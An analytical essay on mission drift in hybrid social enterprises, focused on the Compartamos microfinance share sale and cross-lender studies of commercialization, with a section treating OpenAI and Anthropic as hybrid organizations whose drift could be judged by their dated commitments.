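# Mission drift in social enterprises and its lessons for AI developers

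## What is mission drift, and how can one tell it has happened?

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organization's actions away from its stated mission, usually toward revenue. The term comes mainly from research on social enterprises, which pursue a social mission by selling goods or services. They are one kind of hybrid organization, in which pursuing a social mission and earning commercial revenue are both core activities. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) traces such hybrids back centuries, to cooperatives, hospitals and universities, although talk of "social entrepreneurship" became common only in the 1980s and 1990s. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, are also hybrids, since both profess a mission to benefit humanity and earn billions of dollars from customers.

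### A lender to the poor

Scholars of mission drift have studied microfinance most closely. A microfinance institution makes very small loans to poor people, such as a market trader who needs stock or a seamstress who wants a second machine. Bort et al. (2024) describe these lenders as intermediaries for tiny businesses that mainstream finance excludes. The borrower repays with interest, and the lender lends the money out again.

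Small loans are expensive to make, mainly because they take about as much work as large ones. For either, a loan officer has to meet the borrower, judge whether she can repay, hand over the money and collect the installments. If that work costs $40 per loan, it adds up to 1% of a one-year loan of $4,000 but 20% of a one-year loan of $200. To cover its costs, a lender must therefore charge the poorer borrower a far higher rate, even before allowing for profit or defaults, so a high interest rate is weak evidence of greed. But a lender may also be tempted to cut its cost per dollar by making bigger loans, and people who can carry bigger loans are usually less poor.

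A charity could cover these costs with donations, but the donors' budgets would limit how many people can borrow. Battilana's reasons why founders choose to sell something include a shrinking supply of charitable money and the spread of market thinking and professional management into the social sector. Some founders also want to grow. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes Hot Bread Kitchen, a bakery whose founder wanted product sales to fund its social mission so that it would need fewer grants and could expand. Earning revenue appeals even more to a lender, because if interest covers the costs, each repaid loan pays for the next one.

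Interest income also creates a conflict that a pure charity does not have. When the Brazilian microfinance lender Avante had more defaults than expected, its managers could raise interest rates and pass the cost to borrowers, or hold rates and give up some profit. Battilana reports that they held rates because they expected new mobile technology to raise profitability soon, which it did. If the technology had failed, the same decision might have looked reckless. A hybrid can also drift toward charity, neglecting its finances until it can no longer help anyone, though most of the literature is concerned with drift toward profit.

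### Integrated and differentiated hybrids

Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguish two ideal types of hybrid. In an integrated hybrid, one activity serves both goals, and in the simplest case the paying customers are the people the organization exists to help. The microfinance lender is integrated because each loan earns interest and, if all goes well, helps a poor borrower. A differentiated hybrid earns money from one group and spends it on helping another. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia comes close to this second type. Its profits now fund environmental causes, according to Digital Planet, a research program at Tufts University, and its customers need not benefit from that spending.

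In practice, the line between integrated and other hybrids is blurry. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, draw it by activity, so they count Quinoa, a Berlin school, as integrated. Fees from better-off families pay for children whose families pay nothing, so the payers and beneficiaries differ, but the children share a classroom. In other integrated hybrids, the beneficiaries are workers. Auticon, for instance, employs people on the autism spectrum in information technology. Eldar, in *Social Enterprise & Hybrid Organizations*, says that social enterprises all do business with the people they mean to help, who either buy from them or supply them with something, including labor.

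Drift looks different in integrated and differentiated hybrids. An integrated hybrid can drift without closing any program. Wolf and Mair describe the likely routes: the organization raises prices or adds products that mainly earn profit, a school's share of well-off pupils gradually rises, or a firm founded to employ people with illnesses comes to favor whoever works best under pressure. The activity keeps its name, so an outsider who looks only at the name will miss the change. A differentiated hybrid has a separate social program with its own budget, so an outsider can see whether that budget shrinks. The program is also easier to cut, because the paying customers may never notice.

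Ebrahim and colleagues argue that hybrids of every type have two governance problems. They must answer for two goals and to several principals, the parties on whose behalf their managers are supposed to act.

Social enterprises can measure their financial results much better than their social ones. Standard financial measures, such as return on assets, allow comparison between firms. Battilana notes that the measurement of social results is newer and harder, particularly when cause and effect are uncertain. A board that sees profit every quarter but social results only occasionally will tend to base its decisions on profit, even if every member believes in the mission. Digital Data Divide, a social enterprise in Cambodia, tried to correct for this by counting the disadvantaged people it hired, the scholarships they took up and the staff who moved on to other jobs. Battilana reports that the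 board once learned from this monitoring that the organization had missed its social goals, and turned its attention back to them.

The principals have very unequal power. An investor who dislikes a lender's policy can take the money elsewhere, but a borrower in a village with one lender has no other choice. Wolf and Mair note that beneficiaries often lack alternatives, and warn that over time the wishes of powerful donors or investors may come to outweigh any duty to answer to beneficiaries. Boards seldom make up for this, since the studies Wolf and Mair cite found few social enterprises with a beneficiary representative on the board.

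### OpenAI and Anthropic as hybrids

Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates how this differs from an ordinary company with Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had considered him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest. They must balance these interests, but they have wide leeway in how they measure the public benefit.

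OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. Its application for tax exemption, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) benefits all of humanity. To raise more capital than donors would give, OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns at about 100 times their investment, according to Digital Planet. OpenAI has since replaced that arrangement. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, as even the hostile *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) acknowledges. The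 company's revenue had already passed $3.7 billion in 2024.

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the directors. The company is already very large, with revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque.

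Neither company fits one of the two types cleanly. Customers who use a model to write software or study a disease are part of humanity, so if the product helps them, the sale serves the mission much as a microloan does. But the missions are to benefit everyone, and most of the people whom an AI system may affect have no contract with its maker, which in Eldar's terms means the company does no business with them. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records in an attack that a model helped to plan gains nothing from the attacker's subscription. Safety research, testing and occasional refusals to sell matter most to people in that position, and the company has to pay for all of these with customers' money, as a differentiated hybrid does.

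A developer can reply, with some justification, that selling and protecting are one activity, because safety research requires the most advanced models and only customers can pay for those. But if every sale serves the mission, no sale could count as drift. It therefore seems better to treat an AI developer as an integrated hybrid toward its customers and a differentiated one toward everyone else, and to look for drift mainly in what it does for people who do not pay it.

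### Drift as conduct and drift as perception

Most of the microfinance literature defines drift by what an organization does. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, sum up this older usage as an emergent change in an organization's actions that deviates from its original and perceived identity. On a plain reading, a lender that drops street sellers in favor of shopkeepers has drifted, whether or not anyone outside has noticed.

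Grimes and colleagues themselves define drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders see as central and distinctive about it. Drift in this sense exists only if someone perceives it. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, publicly accused several lenders of a "worrying 'mission drift.'" Under this definition his perception was already part of the drift, whereas under the older one his accusation was a claim about the lenders that might be false.

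The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same company, as they do for Google. When it launched in 1998, Google's stated mission was to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful. It later entered robotics, health and biotechnology, which Grimes and colleagues count as deviations from that mission. But audiences saw the new businesses as deliberate extensions of what Google already was, and judged them rational and enterprising. Fourteen years after the launch, co-founder Larry Page suggested that Google had outgrown its mission statement. Google's conduct had changed greatly, but audiences perceived little discontinuity. The reverse can also happen. A lender that raises its rates because its costs have risen may look like a profiteer to people who don't know what a $200 loan costs to make.

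Work by Grimes and colleagues may help explain why Google's audience did not object. They suggest that people judge whether a change is true to the organization and, separately, whether it responds to a changing world. Changes that leaders visibly coordinate look intentional, and so more authentic than the same changes made piecemeal. Changes to the core of a business, such as whom it serves, look more responsive than changes to peripheral activities. Grimes and colleagues also expect core changes to come most often from organizations with very little spare money, which depend on outsiders, and from those with a great deal, which can afford undisciplined bets. They argue for these propositions and illustrate them with company histories, but do not test them on data.

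Their account rightly allows that drift may be good for an organization. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, stayed close to its original business and did not rent DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded. But the older definition is better for judging whether a company has kept its promises, because a company can manage perceptions. According to Grimes and colleagues, it can play the change down, justify it under the existing mission, or restate its identity so broadly that old and new activities both fit. Any of these might close the perceived gap without changing the company's conduct. Public accusations of drift are still useful because they suggest where to look.

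### The evidence that a finding of drift needs

If mission drift is a change in an organization's conduct relative to its mission, then to show that it has happened, one needs a dated commitment, evidence of a later change in conduct or use of resources, and a check on whether the mission could justify that change.

The date of a commitment matters because organizations rewrite their missions. Mark Zuckerberg long said that Facebook existed to make the world more open and connected. After public criticism of its effects on society, the company adopted a new statement about giving people the power to build community. It would be a mistake to judge Facebook's earlier conduct by the later statement. The commitment also has to exclude something. Almost any loan book is compatible with "we fight poverty", but if a lender says "we lend to women in these districts who have no bank account", an outsider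 can count how many of its loans fit that description.

To count as drift, a change should show up in what the organization does or in where its money, staff and equipment go, and it should last. If Avante had raised its rates for one bad season, that would hardly have been drift, but keeping them high for years after defaults had fallen might well have been. A new slogan or an angry resignation letter can suggest such a change but isn't enough to show that it happened.

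Checking whether a change was justified is the hardest part, and people who are already suspicious tend to skip it. Suppose a lender's average loan doubles in five years. The lender may have abandoned the poor, prices may have risen, old borrowers may have prospered and come back for larger loans, or the lender may have taken on richer clients so that their interest would help pay for the smallest loans. Telling these apart requires knowing how many very poor people still borrow, how large first loans to new clients are, and where the extra income went. If fewer poor people borrow and the extra income went to shareholders, the larger loans can't be explained as serving the mission.

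An explanation is worth little if no fact could contradict it. Similarly, when the mission and the need for revenue favor the same decision, that decision cannot show which one the managers were following. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." Avante's managers faced a test of this kind when borrowers defaulted, and an observer could learn much more about them from that decision than from a year of easy profits.

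Growth alone therefore doesn't show whether a lender has drifted from its mission. A lender that grows from ten thousand poor borrowers to a million has done more of what it promised, provided that its borrowers are still poor and still benefit from the loans. High profit is also ambiguous, because it can come from efficient lending or from overcharging people who have nowhere else to borrow. The long dispute over the Mexican lender Compartamos, which sold shares to the public in 2007, is largely about which of these explains its profits.

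A new legal form is no better as evidence. Companies can formally adopt a mission as well as drop one. The software company Veeva Systems, for example, went public as a conventional corporation in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Either kind of change may have little effect in practice. Wolf and Mair cite research on European social enterprises that often used legal forms to gain legitimacy with outsiders, for instance by adding a nonprofit arm to a for-profit company. Still, managers come under new pressures when a nonprofit becomes a company, which is a good reason to watch what they do next.

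The same caution applies to arguments from incentives. Lévesque holds that the leading AI companies, whatever their structure, end up resolving any tension in favor of financial interest, and she points to the enormous sums they must raise to train and run their systems. Economists use the term "amoral drift" for a related idea, that market pressure leads companies to drop social commitments. Such pressure makes drift more likely, perhaps much more likely, but whether OpenAI or Anthropic has drifted depends on the particular promises each made and the decisions that followed.

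## Was the Compartamos share sale a case of drift?

Compartamos, Mexico's largest microfinance lender, began in 1990 as a charity that lent to poor women. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of it on the stock market for roughly $450 million. Its borrowers were then paying around 100% a year in interest and tax. Some people in microfinance thought the sale betrayed the charity's ideals, while others took it as proof that lending to the poor could attract large investments.

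### From charity to listed bank

Compartamos grew out of Gente Nueva, a youth organization that ran food and health programs in poor Mexican communities. InSight's *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007) recounts this history. Its publisher, ACCION, is an American nonprofit that invests in microfinance and later became a shareholder. Lending started in the southern states of Oaxaca and Chiapas, where groups of women guaranteed one another's loans. Over the first decade, aid agencies and Mexican donors contributed $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans, according to CGAP (2007), a donor consortium hosted by the World Bank. CGAP had supplied $2 million of this, so its case study of the share sale partly reviews its own judgment.

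The high interest rates that later caused the scandal date from this charitable period. In 1995 the Mexican currency fell sharply and inflation soared, and Compartamos raised its effective annual rate above 100% so that interest would still cover its costs. When inflation subsided, the managers discussed lowering the rate. They had almost no direct competitors, so they were able to keep it high, and they did so to pay for expansion because they wanted to reach a million poor women as soon as possible.

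The donors did little to discourage high interest rates. *To whom should we be fair* (Ashta and Hudon, 2009) lists the targets that CGAP attached to its grant in 1996: late payments below 10%, at least 25% more clients each year, and a yearly target for return on assets. None concerned the interest rate. Compartamos met the profitability targets within six months. CGAP admits that it gave little thought to what the lender might charge ten years later. It had trusted the founders' motives to keep rates reasonable, or future competition if those motives failed.

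By 2000 the charity had about 64,000 borrowers and could not expect commercial banks to lend it much, so it moved its lending into a for-profit finance company. The company's shareholders paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000. This conversion came seven years before the listing. The company began selling bonds in 2002 and obtained a full banking license in 2006, which allowed it to take deposits. By the end of that year it had 616,500 borrowers. The number of borrowers grew by 24% a year in the charity's last four years and 46% a year in the company's first six.

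The charity became the largest shareholder in the new company. ACCION and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank that invests in private business, also held shares. Among the private shareholders, the company's own directors and managers held 23.7% and other Mexican investors held 8.5%.

| Shareholder | Stake before the sale | Stake sold | Stake after the sale | Approximate proceeds |
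|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartamos charity | 39.2% | 7.4% | 31.8% | over $100 million |
| ACCION's fund | 18.1% | 9.0% | 9.0% | $135 million |
| IFC | 10.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | 11.0% | 21.2% | over $150 million |
| New investors | none | none | 29.9% | none |

At the offer price, the whole bank was worth about $1.5 billion, or 250 times the $6 million its shareholders originally paid. Money that doubles every year for eight years grows 256-fold, so their return was roughly 100% a year.

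Part of this gain came from profits kept in the company, which had raised its book value (its assets minus its debts) 21-fold, from $6 million to $126 million. The rest came from the new investors paying about 12 times book value. ACCION correctly pointed out that the sale proceeds came from the financial markets, not from poor clients. CGAP replies that the markets paid so much because they expected the high profits to continue, and those profits came from the clients. It estimates that if profits had been two-thirds lower, the shares would have sold for about two-thirds less.

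### What the interest paid for

CGAP measures the price of credit by the lender's yield, which is its annual interest income divided by its average outstanding loans. In 2005 the yield at Compartamos was 86%, and value-added tax brought the cost to borrowers to about 100%. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, later calculated a rate of about 119% using a different measure, which counted what a client could have earned by keeping each early payment in her business.

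MicroCapital reports that the bank quoted clients 4% a month on loans with an annual rate of 105%. Both figures can describe the same loan if the bank charges the 4% on the original sum throughout, because a borrower who repays weekly owes, on average, only about half of that sum. But a client who multiplied 4 by 12 would have expected to pay 48% a year.

For every $100 it had out on loan in 2005, Compartamos took in $88.30, including a little interest on its own investments. It spent $36.40 of this on staff, branches and other running costs, and paid $13.60 for the money it had borrowed. It set aside $3.40 for bad loans and paid $11.30 in tax, which left $23.60 in profit.

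Most of the price therefore reflected costs, and it would have been high by world standards even with no profit. CGAP estimates that Compartamos could have lowered its yield from 86% to 68% if it had accepted a return on shareholders' equity of 15%, which was normal for Mexican banks, instead of more than 50%. A woman who owed $450 all year would have saved about $80. The estimate seems to leave the tax bill unchanged. If most of that tax was on profit, Compartamos would have owed less, and the yield could perhaps have dropped to the low sixties.

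Jonathan Lewis, the founder of a fund that finances microfinance institutions, blamed the running costs too. In "Microloan Sharks", an article for Stanford Social Innovation Review, he compared the 36% that Compartamos spent on operations with a worldwide median of 15%, and suggested poor management. But this comparison is misleading, because small loans cost more per dollar and Compartamos made very small loans by Mexican standards. The Star Tribune reported that serving one client cost around $152 a year, about a third of the average loan of $450. CGAP found that Compartamos served 197 borrowers per employee, more than any other Mexican microfinance institution that reported its figures. High profit is a better explanation than waste for the part of the price that the managers could have changed.

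Muhammad Yunus objected to the interest rate itself. "There is no justification whatsoever to charge hundred percent," he told the American broadcaster PBS, as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *NYT Microcredit Story Raises a Tough Question* (2008). Ashta and Hudon report his rule of thumb that a lender charging more than its cost of funds plus 15% is behaving like a moneylender.

Applied to the 2005 accounts, this rule would have capped the yield at about 29%, less than the running costs alone. Compartamos would have had to make much larger loans, rely on permanent subsidies or shut down. Yunus's standard came from Bangladesh, and as the Center for Global Development explains, skilled staff in Latin America cost more relative to the size of loan that clients can handle. Other lenders to poor Mexicans also had high yields, including 67% at Pro Mujer and 89% at FINCA. Yunus was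 right that Compartamos charged more than it needed to, but the excess was about a fifth of the price, far less than his rule implies.

### Growth as a justification

The company defended its profits by arguing that they let it reach more poor people sooner. It kept more than 80% of the profit it made after 2000 and lent that money out again. InSight concedes that Compartamos could have charged somewhat less, but says the company preferred to use the money to serve another 550,000 clients. InSight also argues that access matters more to clients than price. Some informal lenders in Mexico charged 10% a month or much more, so a woman Compartamos didn't reach might have paid more elsewhere or gone without a loan.

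Under this defense, existing borrowers pay for future ones. Ashta and Hudon observe that people waiting for a loan may favor high rates, because the profits bring the lender to their village sooner, but will want low rates once they have borrowed. Lewis (2007), in *What Would Leland Stanford Do*, asks why today's borrower should overpay so that tomorrow's can have the same opportunity. He accepts that interest must cover a lender's costs, but rejects charging the poor extra to give investors an attractive return.

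CGAP finds the growth argument convincing for the years when Compartamos was a charity. Replacing the profits it retained in that period would have taken another $7 million in grants, for an operation that already covered its costs, and socially minded lenders were scarce. The surplus also belonged entirely to an organization that served poor Mexicans, so if it overcharged some poor women, it did so to lend to others.

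The argument became much weaker after 2000, because public agencies and social investment funds were by then competing to fund successful microfinance lenders. CGAP is almost certain that Compartamos turned some of them away. The company also had room to borrow more, with only $1.35 of debt for each dollar of equity. Yet at the end of 2006, retained profits financed about 41% of its assets. Selling new shares to social investors could have replaced some of that money and let the company lower its rates, though it would have diluted the existing owners.

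Compartamos had reasons for refusing that were unrelated to greed. It wanted ordinary commercial investors because it hoped to convince Mexican financiers that microfinance was real banking, which it thought was the way to reach the most clients. Large social investors might also have taken control from the founding shareholders.

CGAP takes these reasons seriously and says it does not know what the board discussed. Even so, it seriously questions whether the company gave clients' interests enough weight when they conflicted with those of shareholders. Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, reads the CGAP study as clear confirmation that the profits came at the expense of the poor. CGAP is more hesitant, but its doubts lean toward the same conclusion.

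The growth argument cannot explain the share sale. It was a secondary sale, in which existing owners sold their shares, so the bank received no new money. ACCION's InSight says the bank did not need any. Its capital ratio, which compares a bank's own capital with its risky assets, was 40%, against an average of 16% for Mexican banks. Ashta and Hudon consider a secondary sale inconsistent with charging high rates for the sake of outreach. ACCION's answer meets that objection but raises a worse one, because if the bank's capital ratio was two and a half times the average, it had little reason to go on collecting more from its borrowers.

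ACCION sold shares to spread its risk, since Compartamos made up a large part of its investments, and to move money into younger lenders in other countries. It also hoped to show commercial investors that they could profit from serving the poor. The shareholders gave some thought to the mission too. They preferred a public offering to a sale to a single large bank because such a bank might have changed the lender's direction. They also limited how much any one buyer could order, and no buyer ended up with more than 1% of Compartamos.

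CGAP concludes that the listing exposed a conflict that had existed since 2000, when private shareholders first acquired a claim on the profits. CGAP would have asked the same questions about interest rates if the shares had never been listed. But the listing added to the pressure to increase profits. The new investors had paid 27 times the bank's 2006 earnings, when the average on the Mexican exchange was about 19, so they would do well only if profits kept rising. The three development organizations, which had owned 68% of the shares, now owned just under half.

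### Owners with different aims

Before the sale, those three organizations could have outvoted the private shareholders on any question, but they did not insist on lower interest rates. CGAP finds this more troubling than almost anything else in the case.

Ashta and Hudon suggest that the IFC, ACCION and the charity wanted different things. The IFC exists to promote private enterprise, ACCION to spread microcredit, and the charity to help poor Mexicans. Since none of them had a majority, private investors with 32% could decide the outcome whenever the three disagreed. The managers' shares also tied their personal wealth to profit. Lowering interest rates would have raised a question of fairness to the private shareholders too, since it would have cost them money and a majority normally owes some consideration to the minority. But Ashta and Hudon note that these investors knew about the social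 mission when they bought their shares.

Divided aims probably explain only part of what happened. The charity and ACCION together held 57.3% of the shares, enough to decide an ordinary vote without the IFC or any other shareholder. ACCION says it supported the growth strategy on the board, so it seems more likely that the social shareholders agreed with the high interest rates than that private investors outmaneuvered them.

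The development organizations also gained from those rates. About $16 of the $23.60 in profit on each $100 of loans belonged to them, and the other $7.60 belonged to private shareholders. The charity planned to spend its proceeds from the sale on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans, and ACCION planned to support lenders around the world. These are good causes, but they gave the owners who were supposed to protect borrowers a reason to want high profits. Borrowers in Mexican villages had no say in whether their interest should pay for microfinance on another continent.

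Ashta and Hudon propose a remedy borrowed from credit cooperatives, whose borrowers are also members. Compartamos could have turned part of its retained profits into new shares and given them to its borrowers. The cash would have stayed in the bank to finance growth, and the women who had supplied it would have shared in the gains from the 2007 share sale.

### Evidence from field experiments

Overcharging would matter less if the loans had greatly improved borrowers' lives. ACCION cited strong demand and punctual repayment as signs that clients were satisfied, though CGAP notes that demand proves little, since people also buy cigarettes. In 2008 the Center for Global Development argued that the central question should be whether credit at 100% actually helped poor Mexicans, and that nobody yet knew. It cited research in which very small Mexican businesses earned 20% to 33% a month on additional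 capital. At such returns a loan at 100% a year could easily pay for itself, but these are average returns and don't show how the loans affected women whose businesses failed.

In *Microcredit Impacts*, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) studied the question in northern Sonora, near the Arizona border, where Compartamos had not lent before. In 2009 they divided the area into 250 neighborhoods and towns and picked half at random. Compartamos promoted its loans door to door in those places and withheld them from the others. Violence forced the researchers to drop 12 places, which left 238. The loans went to groups of 10 to 50 women, who guaranteed one another's debts and repaid in 16 weekly installments, at about 110% annual interest. Surveyors then interviewed 16,560 women who had a business, wanted to start one or would consider borrowing. In the places with loans, the interviews took place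 an average of 27 months after lending began.

In the lending areas, 18.9% of the women had borrowed from Compartamos, against 5.8% elsewhere. Angelucci and colleagues compared 37 outcomes. Businesses in the lending areas had higher revenues and expenses, but the researchers detected no increase in profits or household income. Women gained slightly more say in household decisions, and there was some evidence that fewer families sold possessions to pay debts. The researchers found little sign of harm among the people who were doing worst.

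Lending areas had only about 13 more borrowers per 100 women than comparison areas, so the effect on a borrower could be roughly eight times the average difference between the areas. The results therefore make large average benefits or harms unlikely but do not rule out moderate ones. They also show only the effect of adding one more lender where several already operated, because 54% of households in the comparison areas had taken a loan in the previous two years. Credit may have mattered more in the villages of the 1990s, where Compartamos had few rivals. Compartamos helped fund the study, but the researchers kept full control over its conduct and interpretation.

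These findings do not support the claim that Compartamos was a loan shark ruining its clients. They also weaken the company's defense, which depends on the value of reaching more people. If a loan does the average borrower little measurable good, lending to another hundred thousand women is a weaker reason to overcharge existing borrowers. Each of those borrowers would certainly have gained from paying $80 a year less in interest.

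The Sonora trial compared loans at 110% interest with no new loans, so it cannot show what would have happened at a lower rate. J-PAL's *Interest Rate Sensitivity Among Village Banking Clients in Mexico* describes a separate countrywide experiment with Compartamos, in which Karlan and Zinman studied the effect of interest rates. How much a rate cut would cost shareholders depends on how much more clients would borrow at the lower rate.

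If Compartamos had earned $10 less on every $100 it lent in 2005, it would have needed to lend about 40% more to make the same pre-tax profit. This estimate, based on its accounts for that year, assumes that each extra dollar cost as much to lend as the existing ones. If existing clients had taken larger loans, which require little additional work, an increase of about 16% would have been enough. But a lender can afford a rate cut that lowers its profits, as long as it still covers its costs and can attract capital. CGAP's estimate that a yield of 68% would have left a normal profit does not depend on clients borrowing more.

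Later events suggest that Compartamos could have charged lower rates. By 2009 its yield had fallen to 72.8%, according to the Center for Global Development. Ashta and Hudon say that the controversy over the listing forced the managers to cut rates. Competition may also have contributed, although Finsol, the most serious rival in 2006, had a yield of 81% that year and so was not charging much less. Compartamos kept growing after the cuts and had 2.3 million borrowers by 2012, which makes it unlikely that growth depended on a yield of 86%. This does not prove that it could have made the same cut in 2003, because deposits may have lowered its funding costs in the meantime.

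### Where the drift lies

Compartamos can be judged by the commitments it made, though it never promised a particular interest rate. It set out to bring credit to a million poor women, and even after the conversion in 2000 it said it balanced its shareholders' profits against its clients' welfare.

There is little evidence that Compartamos abandoned the poor. Its average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, which some critics took as a sign of richer clients. But CGAP explains that Compartamos had relaxed its limit on first loans, and that nearly all new clients immediately chose the largest amount available. The earlier average was therefore low partly because the lender was cautious, not only because its clients were poor. Even the larger loans were only about 6% of Mexican income per person. CGAP would want to see branches moving into wealthier neighborhoods before it called this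 drift, and it adds that public data are almost never enough to tell.

The conversion in 2000 changed who owned the profit, but it did not raise interest rates. The charity was already charging more than 100% in 1995, and yields before 2005 were higher than that year's 86%. Until the conversion, all of the profit served poor Mexicans. Afterwards, about a third belonged to private shareholders, who took out more than $150 million in 2007 and kept shares worth about $300 million. High rates had been a reasonable way to finance growth when the charity had few other sources of capital, but the company kept them high after it had found others.

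Compartamos drifted from its mission, but in a limited way. It kept serving the clients it had promised to serve, while giving shareholders more of the benefit, at those clients' expense, than its mission could justify. This happened mainly between 2000 and 2007, and the share sale let shareholders turn the resulting gains into cash. The evidence falls short of proof, because the board's discussions are private and its members may have sincerely believed that commercial success was the fastest way to help the poor. The most useful evidence of their priorities would be their reasons for not cutting interest rates in the years before the listing, when social investors were offering the company money.

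## Do microfinance lenders leave the poor behind when they commercialize?

Compartamos kept lending to poor women after it became a company, but one lender's experience may not be typical. Studies of hundreds of lenders mostly find that commercial lenders make larger loans than nonprofits, and that a nonprofit's average loan grows sharply around the time it becomes a company with shareholders. It is much harder to tell whether poor borrowers lost anything as a result, because the main studies did not measure how poor the borrowers were.

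Researchers instead use average loan size to estimate how poor a lender's clients are, which they call its depth of outreach. They assume that poorer people take smaller loans. The measure seems reasonable for rough comparisons between lenders, but it works much less well for testing whether a particular lender has changed.

### Nonprofit and commercial lenders compared

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2009), in *Microfinance Meets the Market*, used data from 2002 to 2004 to compare 346 lenders that together served nearly 18 million borrowers. To allow for differences between countries, they divided each lender's average loan by the income of people at the 20th percentile, who are poorer than about 80% of the population. The table gives their figures for the median lender of each kind.

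| | Nonprofits | Profitable nonprofits | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loan, as a share of income at the 20th percentile | 48% | 60% | 224% |
| Women among borrowers | 85% | 86% | 52% |
| Running costs per $100 of loans | $26 | $21 | $12 |
| Interest rate after inflation | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| Return on equity | 3.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |

The banks apparently served much better-off people. They also charged about half as much interest, because large loans cost less per dollar to make. But profitable nonprofits served similar clients to other nonprofits, which suggests that a lender can profit without moving to richer borrowers. *Financial Performance and Outreach*, an earlier study of 124 lenders by the same three economists, also found that lenders could profit while serving the poor, although it reported a trade-off between profit and serving the very poorest.

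The gap between banks and nonprofits was at least as wide in later data. In *The Microfinance Business Model* (2017), Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch examined data on 1,335 lenders from 2005 to 2009. The median nonprofit's average loan was half the income of people at the 20th percentile, and the median bank's was 3.6 times that income. Among lenders that made small loans, banks charged more than nonprofits, so the banks' lower average rates came from their larger loans.

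Commercial lenders also still relied on subsidies. The 2009 comparison had put the median bank's subsidy at zero. In the later one, Cull and colleagues also counted the benefit of donated capital, and assumed that lenders without cheap loans would have had to pay the local prime rate, which banks charge their safest customers. By this measure, banks received more subsidy per borrower than nonprofits, and only 36% of borrowers had a lender that could cover its costs without subsidies.

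A larger and more recent study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, uses data on 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. For-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger average loans, but were not detectably more profitable. The paper treats the larger loans as a sign of mission drift, but the evidence is weak because the difference in loan size is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second measure of outreach to the poor, which compares a lender's share of its country's borrowers with its share of lenders' assets, shows no significant difference.

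A gap between two groups of lenders also doesn't show that any lender changed, since a bank may always have lent to shopkeepers rather than street sellers. American Banker's *Microlending* describes research by Wry and Zhao, who found that for-profit start-ups had outnumbered nonprofit ones since 2005 and that for-profits' average loans were nearly twice as large. These new lenders could move the whole industry toward better-off clients even if no older lender changed whom it served.

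### Lenders followed over time

*Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) examines rating agencies' reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries, covering 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow over the period, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Lending to groups and in rural areas became more common, though fewer lenders gave priority to women. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry as a whole had not drifted.

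The average could hide some drift. Most lenders supplied only about four years of data, and lenders with small loans may have joined the sample late, offsetting increases at other lenders. Lenders also usually sought ratings to attract outside funding, so the sample leaves out many that weren't seeking it.

Mersland and Strøm also asked what makes loans grow. A simplified version of their model, which leaves out deposits and risk, is:

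average loan = (profit per client + running cost per client) ÷ margin per dollar lent

Pressure for profit need not push out poor borrowers, who tend to take smaller loans, if the lender becomes more efficient. Suppose the lender charges 25 percentage points more interest than it would pay to borrow, and each client costs $40 a year to serve. To make $10 of profit per client, it needs an average loan of $200. If its owners want $20, the average must rise to $240. But if it also cuts its costs to $30 per client, it can earn the $20 on loans of $200.

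The data fit this account. Average loans were larger where profit or cost per client was higher, and the effect of cost was about one and a half times that of profit. However, larger loans also bring in more profit and may take more work per client, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Mersland and Strøm tried to separate them statistically, using earlier values of profit and cost along with conditions in each country.

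They ended by calling for research on nonprofits that had become companies. Conversions had begun in 1992, when the Bolivian nonprofit PRODEM turned its lending business into a bank, BancoSol. Mersland later worked with D'Espallier, Goedecke and other colleagues on *From NGOs to banks* (2016), a study that followed 66 converted lenders from 1993 to 2011. They used each lender's record before conversion to predict its later costs, interest rates and profits, then compared the predictions with what happened.

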